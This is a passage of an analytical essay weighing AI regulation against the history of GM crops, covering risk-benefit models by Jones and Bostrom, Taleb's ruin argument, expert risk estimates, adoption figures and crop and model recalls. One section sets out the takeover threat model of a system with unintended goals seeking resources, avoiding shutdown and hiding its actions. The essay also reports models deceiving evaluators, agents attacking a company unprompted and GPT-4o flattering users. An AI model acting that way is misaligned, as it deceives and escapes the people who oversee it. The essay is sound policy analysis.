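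The test also becomes unstable when the stakes are very large. If someone counts 8 trillion people who might live in the future, the threshold in the second case falls to about one in eight million, and no survey or experiment can distinguish a risk that small from zero. The same person also has to count the remote dangers of delay. If a year without better AI made extinction by some engineered disease one in four million more likely, the delay would do more harm than good. The answer then depends on guesses that nobody can check. Anyone could also demand a ban on almost anything by describing a large enough disaster.

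The weak form of the precautionary principle is compatible with this test, and so is an innovation principle that only requires officials to take into account the losses from delay. Under both, people can compare the losses from the two kinds of error. The strong forms of these principles rule out that comparison. Estimating probabilities is pointless if no benefit could ever justify a risk of extinction, or if no risk could justify holding back an invention.

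### Growth against the risk of extinction

Counting only lives leaves out the prosperity that AI might bring. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for much faster economic growth.

Jones's first model compares the benefit of one more year of AI with the risk of extinction. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. Suppose a year of AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. The expected loss is 1 per cent of six years' consumption, or 6 per cent of one year's, which is less than the gain. If the chance of extinction is 2 per cent, the loss is 12 per cent and society should not use the AI. Jones says he made up both probabilities, but they show how a small change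 in the risk can reverse the answer.

As people grow richer, they value a year of life more relative to extra consumption, so society should eventually stop running the AI. How soon depends on relative risk aversion, written *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. When *γ* is 2 or 3, well-being has a ceiling, and people in rich countries are already fairly near it. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 per cent and *γ* is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction overall. If *γ* is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent.

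In a second model, society either adopts AI and faces the whole risk at once, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live to 100 on average. Jones calculates the highest risk of extinction at which adopting AI is still worthwhile:

| Risk aversion (*γ*) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, and people live twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
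| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With *γ* at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because it can't add much to people's well-being. Longer lives change the result far more than wealth does. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction, since both affect whether people stay alive. The strongest argument for AI is therefore the one people make for Golden Rice, that people die when it is delayed, rather than the one about farm incomes.

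In this model, the poor should accept more risk than the rich because extra consumption is worth more to them. Similarly, Europeans gave up little by refusing GM crops, while African farmers had the most to gain from them. A rich country that sets the world's pace on AI could be too cautious for everyone else, although with AI everyone would also share the danger.

Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI brings wealth but not longer lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because more future generations are at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent in one of Jones's examples. This is partly because longer lives mean more people are alive at any time, and his measure adds up everyone's well-being. But a society could also increase its population by having more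 children, without risking extinction, so this result only weakly supports taking the risk with AI.

Jones also points out that his models treat a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, but many people think extinction is much worse. His cutoffs therefore leave out much of what distinguishes catastrophic harm from limited harm, and someone who included it would accept less risk.

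The second model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) adds it. Houlden corrected his code in August 2025 because it had missed the best solution in some cases, and the corrected version favours a pause under some assumptions. Society could also spend money to make AI safer, and *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) lists a more recent paper by Jones on how much to spend. His earlier figures suggest a large sum. If avoiding one death is worth about $10 million, as he assumes, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person.

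Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast to adopt a technology whose dangers become clear only gradually. In their model, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. The argument resembles the one for waiting on sugar beet because in both cases some of the damage may be irreversible.

They also find that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it *more slowly*. Although faster improvement means larger benefits, an early delay gives up only the modest output of an immature technology, while an early mistake may leave society stuck with a far more powerful and harmful one. A government that adopts fast-improving AI slowly would gain information while giving up little output. The result would not apply to a technology whose harm stays the same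 however productive it becomes, which is closer to the case of insect-resistant maize.

Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that companies will adopt a new technology too quickly if they do not bear all the damage they cause. A single rule for every industry would help but would usually be too crude. Their conclusions support slower adoption where a failure would spread, such as in power grids, and faster adoption elsewhere, but not a general ban.

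### The deaths that delay would cause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make human extinction a subject of academic research, and he warned early about AI. He now argues forcefully for building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and for building it soon. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) begins with the fact that roughly 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the comparison of AI development to Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play roulette stays healthy.

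The basic calculation is short. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any *x* below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. Bostrom calls it "clear" in one version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and "plausible" in another, that people would live longer on average if someone developed superintelligence reasonably soon.

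The 97 per cent figure compares launching now with never launching, so it is no argument against a delay. Bostrom therefore adds a model in which safety research lowers the risk each year while people continue to die of other causes. The table gives some of his results for the best delay, before any discounting of future years:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
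|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent and expects slow progress on safety should want no delay. But someone who puts it at 50 per cent and expects it to fall by a tenth each year should want to wait more than nine years. Discounting generally lengthens the delays. At a 3 per cent discount rate and a 50 per cent risk that never falls, society should never launch superintelligence, unless life afterwards would also be much better than it is now.

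Under many assumptions, Bostrom favours moving quickly until superintelligence is possible and then pausing briefly before releasing it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers would learn most during that pause, because they could study the system itself. In one version of his model, they test the system repeatedly, release it soon if it passes and keep working on it if it fails. This is close to requiring approval before release, as long as the authority decides within months or a few years. The approach also needs tests that a superintelligent system could not cheat.

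Bostrom lists ways in which a pause in AI development could backfire. It could come too early and discredit later warnings, or push development into secret military programmes. Enforcing it might require a dangerous system of control. A short moratorium could also become a permanent ban in practice. Europe's treatment of maize 1507 illustrates this last danger well, and GM crops are better evidence of it than of anything about AI's risks.

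Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long worked on AI risk, objects strongly to Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he complains that Bostrom counts only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work stressed the quadrillions who might live in the far future. Bostrom states this limit openly and warns that other factors matter too, but the limit largely determines the result. If future generations count, extinction destroys far more than the remaining lives of eight billion people, and even a long delay could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk enough.

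Häggström also doubts that people have the preferences built into the model. He thinks few would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom partly accounts for this by giving extra years less value as life gets longer, which lengthens the recommended delays a little. Finally, Häggström argues that nobody may gamble with everyone's life without consent, and asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. That agreement would be hard to obtain for a pause as well. If Bostrom is right about the medicine, a pause would also lead to some deaths, mostly among the old and the sick.

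The benefits are also less certain than they are in Bostrom's model, which assumes that a successful launch would quickly bring rejuvenation to everyone. Golden Rice took more than two decades to go from prototype to farmers' fields, and regulation was only part of the reason. Even if superintelligence designed a cure for ageing in a week, doctors would still have to test it, factories would have to make it, and somebody would have to pay for it.

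### The claim that GM crops threatened ruin

Opponents of AI regulation have a good answer to anyone who treats catastrophic harm as a separate case, because some people made the same argument about GM crops. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) limit strict precaution to threats of "ruin", which they define as total and irreversible loss on a global scale. They argue that GM crops pose such a threat but that nuclear power, in small quantities, does not.

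Their argument starts from the claim that ruin lasts forever and is therefore infinitely bad. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, outweighs every finite benefit, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis stops working. They add that small risks accumulate. If people take a risk *p* of ruin *n* times, the chance that ruin happens at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At a risk of one in 10,000, this chance is about 10 per cent after 1,000 exposures and 63 per cent after 10,000.

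Taleb and colleagues argue that scientists can recognise a threat of ruin without estimating its probability, by asking whether a failure would stay local or spread. A reactor accident can be terrible, but its effects are mostly local and researchers have studied them closely, so governments can weigh the risks and benefits. GM plants can cross with wild relatives and spread beyond anyone's control. Farmers plant a few varieties over enormous areas, and maize ends up in a large share of processed food. In traditional breeding, a harmful variety usually fails in one place before it can spread, but Taleb and colleagues think genetic engineering skips this slow selection.

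"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" rejects the argument that GM crops are safe because they haven't caused a catastrophe so far. Surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the gun is empty, and a long record without ruin is weak evidence about something that can happen only once. The paper also doesn't defer to biologists, arguing that to learn a gambler's chance of going broke, one should ask an expert in probability, not the carpenter who built the roulette wheel. It compares promoting GM crops as a remedy for hunger to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money.

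The weakest step in this argument is the assumption of an infinite loss. A ban on GM crops also has some tiny chance of contributing to ruin, for instance through a famine that leads to a nuclear war. With an infinite loss on both sides, the calculation no longer favours either. Taleb and colleagues try to avoid paralysis by treating some risks as practically zero, because nature has survived trillions of small variations. But if evidence can justify treating a risk as practically zero, evidence about GM crops has to count as well.

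The argument about accumulation has a similar gap, because it requires the risk to stay roughly the same from one crop to the next. If the first crop carried a risk of one in 10,000 and each later crop carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would never exceed one in 5,000, however many crops breeders released.

Ecologists have tested part of the claim about uncontrolled spread. In a British study published in *Nature* in 2001, they sowed GM and conventional rapeseed, maize, sugar beet and potatoes in 12 habitats and followed them for ten years. The GM plants were never more invasive or persistent than the conventional ones, and nearly all the populations died out within a few years. Crop plants depend on farmers and usually compete badly with weeds. The study is direct evidence against the idea that an ordinary GM crop would take over an ecosystem, but the researchers warned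 that other traits, such as drought tolerance, might give a plant an advantage in the wild.

Planting the same variety everywhere is dangerous whether or not the crop is genetically engineered. Taleb and colleagues themselves illustrate the danger with the Irish potato famine. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15 per cent of the American maize crop because most of the hybrids shared a trait that made them vulnerable. Breeders had produced those hybrids without genetic engineering, and seed companies replaced the vulnerable types within about two years. Requiring farmers to plant more varied crops would address this danger better than banning one method of breeding.

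AI fits the structure of this argument at least as well as GM crops do. Engineers design it from the top down, a few models serve hundreds of millions of people, and a failure could spread across borders. But the most widely used operating systems for phones and computers also fit this description. These features can be a reason to pay attention to a technology, but they aren't enough to show that it threatens extinction.

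### What makes a catastrophic claim credible

For a claim of catastrophic harm to be credible and not merely conceivable, its proponents should be able to explain the mechanism step by step and say what evidence would count against it. Informed people should also assign it more than a negligible probability. The claim is more credible if smaller versions of the harm have already occurred.

The claim that GM crops threaten global ruin does badly on these criteria. Taleb and colleagues describe how a harmful gene could spread, but not how its spread would end civilisation. They treat decades without disaster as almost irrelevant, and few biologists think global ruin is a serious possibility. Observed problems, such as herbicide-resistant weeds, have been limited. The risk was conceivable, and in 1999 it might have justified some research, but it never became credible enough to outweigh the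 crops' large benefits.

AI could cause catastrophic harm if a system pursued goals its developers did not intend. Developers train systems that plan and act on their own, and hope to make them more capable than people, but training does not reliably give a system the intended goals. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and no risk of being switched off, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to seek these things and to hide what it was doing. If it was better than people at hacking, persuasion and science, people might be unable to stop it. Even without such a system, a person could cause a catastrophe by using AI to make a disease far deadlier than any natural one.

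Each step is open to dispute. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, takes the danger seriously but thinks that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often such neat stories turn out to be wrong. He thinks it is hard to predict from first principles how an AI system will behave. Häggström replies that if Amodei has learned something in the laboratory that refutes the argument, he should explain what it is. The last step, from a misbehaving system to everyone's death, has the least evidence.

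The second criterion gives a mixed result because researchers can test only parts of the claim. The trial in which AI gave novices no clear advantage in virus work counted against one version of it, at least for the models of 2025. The fear of losing control should also weaken if systems become far more capable over several years while showing fewer and fewer signs of pursuing unwanted goals. But proponents expect a dangerous system to behave well while people are watching. Unless they can say which findings would distinguish honest behaviour from concealment, sceptics can reasonably complain that no evidence could ever reassure proponents.

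Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In the largest survey, conducted by AI Impacts in late 2023, about 2,800 AI researchers gave a median chance of 5 to 10 per cent, depending on the wording, that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Between 38 and 51 per cent of them put the chance at 10 per cent or more. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38 per cent. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but no later survey of comparable size has replaced these figures.

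Individual estimates vary even more. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has put the risk below 0.01 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the award, has said 10 to 20 per cent. In 2025, Amodei gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly", which may include outcomes short of extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has warned of the danger for more than two decades, considers disaster almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods.

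These numbers are all judgements, since nobody has a record of past extinctions from which to calculate a rate. People who choose to work on AI risk are also more likely to believe in it. But opponents of AI rules cannot dismiss the whole range as negligible. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is about 30 times the threshold for the modest benefits in the second invented case, and roughly half the threshold for the enormous benefits in the third. The researchers' 5 per cent is close to Jones's cutoff at a *γ* of 2, far below his cutoff at 1 and well above his cutoff at 3. So people can accept the same estimate of the danger and still disagree about AI because they value wealth, longer lives or future generations differently.

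AI also has observed precursors. Models have deceived their evaluators in tests, and in July 2026 agents attacked a real company without being told to. These events make the early steps of the mechanism more credible than they were a few years ago. But the damage was limited, people found and stopped the agents, and the agents had no plan to take over anything. The events show that a system can escape its limits, but not whether people could recover if a much more capable one did.

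By these criteria, the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe is much stronger than the same claim about GM crops, though nobody has demonstrated it. This difference refutes the argument that AI fears must be groundless because GM fears were, but it doesn't show which restrictions would reduce the danger.

### Rules for catastrophe alone

Several writers, including Cass Sunstein, would keep strict precaution for catastrophes and drop it elsewhere. CAST relied on Sunstein's criticism of the strong precautionary principle, but in the mid-2000s he also proposed a separate principle for catastrophic harm. Under it, regulators should take low-probability disasters seriously and may pay extra to insure against them. If they can't estimate the probabilities at all, they may sometimes choose the option with the least bad worst case, unless that requires an enormous sacrifice. This principle relies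 on much the same distinction between local harm and global ruin that Taleb and colleagues accuse Sunstein of failing to make. It differs from theirs mainly because Sunstein still weighs the downsides of precaution.

A second group wants international law to require such caution. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that governments already have a duty to regulate AI's threat to human survival. They base this duty on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law, and on the right to life in human rights law, which can oblige states to protect people from foreseeable threats. Since the harm would be irreversible, they say, governments can't use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing.

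Druzin and colleagues' evidence for the size of the threat is weaker than they suggest. They report that over a third of AI researchers in a 2022 survey thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, and that these respondents put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or higher. That survey did not ask for a probability, and the 10 per cent figure seems to come from a different one. They also rely on general agreement that the risk is not zero. Taleb and colleagues could say the same about the risk from GM crops, so a legal duty triggered by any risk above zero would require governments to restrict far too much. A duty to investigate credible threats and take proportionate measures would be easier to defend, but it would not settle whether governments should require reports, licences or a pause.

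The legal scholar John McGinnis thinks regulation is the wrong response even if the threat is real. He has argued since 2010 that a ban on advanced AI would fail, because countries need AI for defence and could not verify that their rivals had stopped. Law-abiding countries would fall behind, and less careful ones would build the dangerous systems. He wants governments to fund research into safe AI instead. This argument challenges the Δ*p* in the test, since a restriction that only moves the work elsewhere may not lower the danger. It is weaker against rules that let companies keep building, such as a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities. It also depends on verification remaining impossible, but training a frontier model currently requires large data centres that are hard to hide.

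Some of the people who worry most about AI are otherwise enthusiastic about technology. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, accepted in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023) that opposition to nuclear power did great harm. He compared new technologies to good bets, which a gambler should take often but never stake everything on. If a bet triples your money half the time and otherwise loses all of it, the average return is high, but someone who stakes everything ten times in a row goes broke in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. Nuclear power put part of civilisation's wealth at risk and a GM crop puts less at risk, but Alexander thinks advanced AI might put everything at risk.

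This is the finite version of the argument from ruin. It avoids the main objection to Taleb and colleagues because it does not assume an infinite loss, but it still requires a credible reason to think that everything at stake could be lost.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a similar distinction in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He thinks the benefits of most technology are so large that even a decade of delay does great harm, but he makes an exception for AI because it could replace humans as the most capable species. He prefers to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves, such as vaccines and secure software. In 2025 he added a possible emergency measure, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, whereas Europe's GM moratorium had no time limit.

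Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares go much further. According to Bostrom, they want a global treaty banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, though they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. The history of maize 1507 suggests that such a ban would be very hard to lift. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone can reasonably accept that, but if the risk is near the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent, a ban that nobody could lift might be a larger mistake than no ban.

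## How fast each technology spreads and whether it can be recalled

Critics often say that AI spreads too fast for the GM comparison to hold, which is partly right, but GM crops also spread very quickly where governments allowed them. The critics argue that a crop spreads only as fast as farmers plant it, so people have years to notice a problem and stop, whereas a chatbot can reach hundreds of millions of users before anyone understands its effects.

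### Adoption in figures

Herbicide-tolerant soybeans went from 7 per cent of American soybean area in 1996 to 68 per cent in 2001, according to USDA's *Genetically engineered soybean, cotton, and corn seeds have become widely adopted*. Herbicide-tolerant cotton spread almost as quickly. Insect-resistant maize spread more slowly, and USDA's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States* suggests that its later growth was partly due to new varieties that also killed the corn rootworm and the corn earworm.

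| Measure | Early figure | Later figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbicide-tolerant soybean, share of US soybean area | 7% (1996) | 68% (2001) | 96% (2025) |
| Herbicide-tolerant cotton, share of US cotton area | 10% (1997) | 56% (2001) | 93% (2025) |
| Insect-resistant maize, share of US maize area | 8% (1997) | 19% (2000) | 87% (2025) |
| GM crops worldwide | 1.7 million hectares (1996) | 102 million hectares (2006) | 216 million hectares (2025) |
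| ChatGPT's weekly users | 100 million (November 2023) | 400 million (February 2025) | 1.2 billion (September 2026) |
| US firms using AI | 3.7% (September 2023, old question) | 17.3% (November 2025, new question) | 24.6% (October 2026) |

The latest figure for world GM area comes from the consultancy AgbioInvestor, as reported in AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* (2026). The two earlier figures come from ISAAA, which promotes GM crops and counts somewhat more generously. Its total for 2024, quoted by Human Progress, is already 218.7 million hectares. World area now grows by only 2 or 3 per cent a year, largely because farmers in the main growing countries have little conventional maize, soybean or cotton left to replace. But in China, where GM maize and soybean only recently went on sale, the GM area grew by 79 per cent in 2025.

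OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and counted 100 million weekly users a year later, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Growth has been uneven. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and CTV News reports that OpenAI had expected to reach a billion sooner than it did. It passed a billion in August, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in late September, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. These are OpenAI's own counts, and they don't distinguish people who ask one question a week from those who use ChatGPT all day.

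The figures for American firms are harder to compare over time, because the US Census Bureau has changed its question. It used to ask whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that the share rose by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025, to nearly 10 per cent. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use in *any* business function, and the next result was 17.3 per cent. Most of that jump must be due to the new wording. The share had since risen to 24.6 per cent by early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page of Census data published by the consultancy Kent Applied.

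On 19 October the bureau changed the question again, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The first two results under that wording were 24.2 and 25.0 per cent, so the new name does not seem to have confused many firms.

American farmers adopted herbicide-tolerant soybeans faster than American firms have adopted AI, as a share of the possible market, but the two shares measure different things. The Census figure counts a shop with three employees the same as a supermarket chain, and large firms use AI more. In late 2025, 18 per cent of firms used AI, but 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78 per cent worked at a firm that had adopted some kind of AI. Only 12 per cent of workers used generative AI every day. A firm counts as an AI user even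 if one employee has used it only to draft an advertisement, whereas a farmer who sows herbicide-tolerant soybeans has changed the weed control of the whole field.

### Seeds and software

The difference in speed comes from how people make and replace the product. A seed company has to grow its seed, and a kilogram of soybean seed yields roughly 40 kilograms at harvest, so a company that started with one kilogram would need about six seasons to supply the whole American soybean area. It can fit in two seasons a year by using fields in the southern hemisphere, but breeders must also cross the new gene into the varieties that suit each region. After that, farmers choose their seed once a year, so a farmer who regrets the choice in June has to wait until the next spring to change it.

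A software company can replace the model behind a chatbot for all its users within days, without them installing anything. The main limits are computing capacity, money and the law. When a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, making it an open-weight model, anyone with a good connection can download it in a few hours, and each copy works as well as the original.

Both technologies can go from almost nothing to most of a market within several years, but GM crops spread in yearly steps. Farmers, regulators and buyers can see the results of each harvest before the next planting. AI companies can add a hundred million users in a month without any such break. However, the yearly pause helps only with harms that show up within a season or two. Herbicide-resistant weeds took longer to become a serious problem, and the pause did little to prevent them.

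### Capability, release and changes in work

People who say that AI moves fast may mean that models become more capable quickly, that companies release them to many users quickly, or that AI quickly changes how people work. There is strong evidence that capabilities have grown quickly. METR found in 2025 that the length of the tasks models can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and had grown faster than that in recent years. ChatGPT's user numbers are evidence of rapid release. How much AI has changed work is more contested.

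Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025) that work changes slowly even when models improve quickly. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came when they redesigned the building and the work around small motors, which took about 40 years.

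Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of AI into four stages: new methods, products, early use, and adaptation by organisations and laws. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, use software as an example. Language models are the method and an AI code editor is the product. In early use, individuals make simple apps with it. Adaptation would mean that software became extremely personalised. Each stage has its own limits, and better models do not remove most of them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks are widely known. They think even self-improving AI would run into such obstacles, because these are outside the AI system. They expected the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025.

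Several later surveys support them. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine per cent of the firms used AI, but the executives used it for only an hour and a half a week on average. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 66 per cent of firms used AI to help people with their tasks and only 2 per cent reported cutting jobs. Goldman Sachs surveyed small businesses that had been through its training programme and found that 86 per cent used AI but only 15 per cent had fully built it into their core operations (reported in The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026).

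Other evidence counts against them. The share of American firms using AI grew by about two fifths in under eleven months, measured with the same survey question. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use the service more often and for more kinds of task the longer they have it. In the Goldman Sachs survey, the share of AI-using businesses that used it for financial analysis and planning rose from 18 to 42 per cent in two years. Some industries are also changing faster than national averages suggest. About 40 per cent of firms in the information sector, which includes software publishers, used AI in May 2026, against about 14 per cent in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Yotzov and colleagues asked about the past three years, most of which came before the models that firms use now.

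The surveys therefore show that work had changed slowly up to early 2026, but not that it will continue to. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens concedes that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this would make AI continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that if their view of AI is wrong, it is more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

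If work does change slowly, regulators would have years to watch the effects on jobs, loans or schools and to correct mistakes, which is a reason not to require approval in advance. But the benefits would also arrive slowly, so a delay of some months would do less harm than opponents of regulation suppose, and this weakens the GM precedent as an argument against regulation. A farm that cannot buy a better seed loses money at the next harvest, while a firm that needs five years to reorganise around AI loses little if a new model arrives in June instead of March.

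Slow change in most workplaces does not protect against harm that needs only one user, such as a criminal with a capable model. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it, and that most safeguards belong at the deployment stage. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 poses a problem for this view, because the agents that carried it out were still being tested. The view could still hold if any agent with access to real computers counts as deployed, but deployment would then begin long before release.

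### StarLink maize and LibertyLink rice

A technology that spreads fast is less dangerous if people can recall it. The record for GM crops is encouraging, though recalls were expensive. GM crops have twice entered the US food supply without approval for human food, and both times companies and the authorities removed nearly all of the crop.

StarLink was a Bt maize from Aventis. Its insecticidal protein broke down more slowly in heat and simulated digestion than other Bt proteins, a trait shared by some allergens. The Environmental Protection Agency could not rule out that it caused allergies, so in 1998 it allowed the maize only for animal feed and industrial use. Farmers were supposed to keep it separate from other maize. By 2000 they were growing it on only about 140,000 hectares, less than 0.5% of the American maize area, but its pollen reached neighbouring fields, and grain elevators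 mixed it with ordinary maize.

Campaign groups, rather than regulators, discovered that StarLink corn had entered the food supply. In September 2000 a coalition of these groups sent supermarket food to a private laboratory, which detected StarLink DNA in taco shells. Manufacturers then recalled about 300 products. Aventis gave up its registration, stopped selling the seed and paid to redirect the harvest to animal feed, while mills and exporters tested truckloads of grain. The Centers for Disease Control examined 28 people who might have had allergic reactions and found no evidence that the protein had caused them, though the test could not rule this out completely.

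Aventis and its partners later paid farmers $110 million to settle a lawsuit. The agricultural economists Colin Carter and Aaron Smith estimated that the affair lowered American maize prices by about 7 per cent for at least a year, which hurt even farmers who had never planted StarLink. The withdrawal worked, but slowly. The authorities did not tell millers they could stop checking for StarLink until 2008, after years of tests had found almost none.

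LLRICE601, a herbicide-tolerant variety of LibertyLink rice, escaped from field trials that Aventis ran until 2001. Aventis dropped the variety without seeking approval, and Bayer bought its crop business in 2002. In January 2006 a foreign customer of the American cooperative Riceland found GM material in a shipment of rice. Riceland investigated and alerted Bayer, and the USDA told the public in August. By then the gene had been in commercial long-grain rice for an unknown length of time, and the USDA investigated for more than a year without finding out how it got there.

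The USDA judged the rice safe and approved it that November, but foreign buyers still refused it. Japan stopped importing American long-grain rice, the EU demanded tests on every cargo, and American exporters lost much of their European market for years. Rice-growing states withdrew the affected seed varieties, which removed nearly all of the gene from later harvests. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay about 11,000 farmers up to $750 million.

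Nobody has shown that either crop made anyone ill, so opponents of precaution can count both as false alarms in which the response did all the damage. That is fair for the rice but less clear for StarLink, because the agency had a specific reason for concern and the withdrawal ended people's exposure before anyone could know whether the concern was justified.

Both recalls depended on facts about the plants. The companies knew the inserted DNA, so laboratories could test for it cheaply. Most farmers buy new maize seed every year, and maize and rice rarely persist for long in North America without farmers' help. A gene for herbicide tolerance in a vigorous weed would be much harder to remove. A recall also requires someone to test for the problem. A customer's test revealed the problem with LibertyLink rice five years after its last trial.

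### Withdrawing a model

A company that runs a model on its own computers and serves customers over the internet can withdraw it faster than anyone could recall a crop. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which then had roughly 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people to the point of praising harmful decisions. Users noticed at once, and OpenAI began to restore the old version three days after finishing the update, whereas a recall of that size would take years with maize.

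OpenAI withdrew the model quickly because the fault was obvious. Its tests before release had not checked for flattery, and some testers had felt that something was wrong but could not measure it. Other faults might take months to notice. If a model wrote code with a subtle weakness, for example, that code would remain in other people's systems after OpenAI had withdrawn the model. Withdrawal also does not help if someone has already stolen the model's parameters.

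Customers can also resist a withdrawal. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and so many users objected that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Refusing them would have been harder if hospitals or power companies had depended on the old model.

An open-weight model cannot be recalled in this sense. In February 2023 Meta offered the parameters of its LLaMA model to approved researchers only. About a week later someone posted them on an internet forum. Meta had copies removed from some websites, but anyone who had downloaded the files could keep them, share them and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Unlike a crop, a model file does not rot or need replanting each year, and no test like the one for StarLink can find copies on private computers.

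Open-weight models can be partly recalled. Websites that host a model can stop distributing it, and the largest models need computers that few individuals own, so a takedown would reduce casual use. Old models also lose users as better ones appear. This would be enough for most faults, but it would do little about a model that could help build a biological weapon, because someone could still use a remaining copy.

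In October 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the leading models by about three months on average, according to an index that combines many benchmarks. The gap may have changed since, and it may be longer for particular dangerous skills. But if it is close to three months, a company that discovers a dangerous ability in its hosted model six months after release may be able to withdraw the model, but others may already have published open-weight models with a similar ability. A regulator who relies on recall would have to learn of the danger before open-weight models caught up.

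A published model is available in every country on the same day, including those that would have prohibited it. GM crops offer no exact parallel, since GM fields in Iowa did not endanger anyone in Spain.

### The Collingridge dilemma

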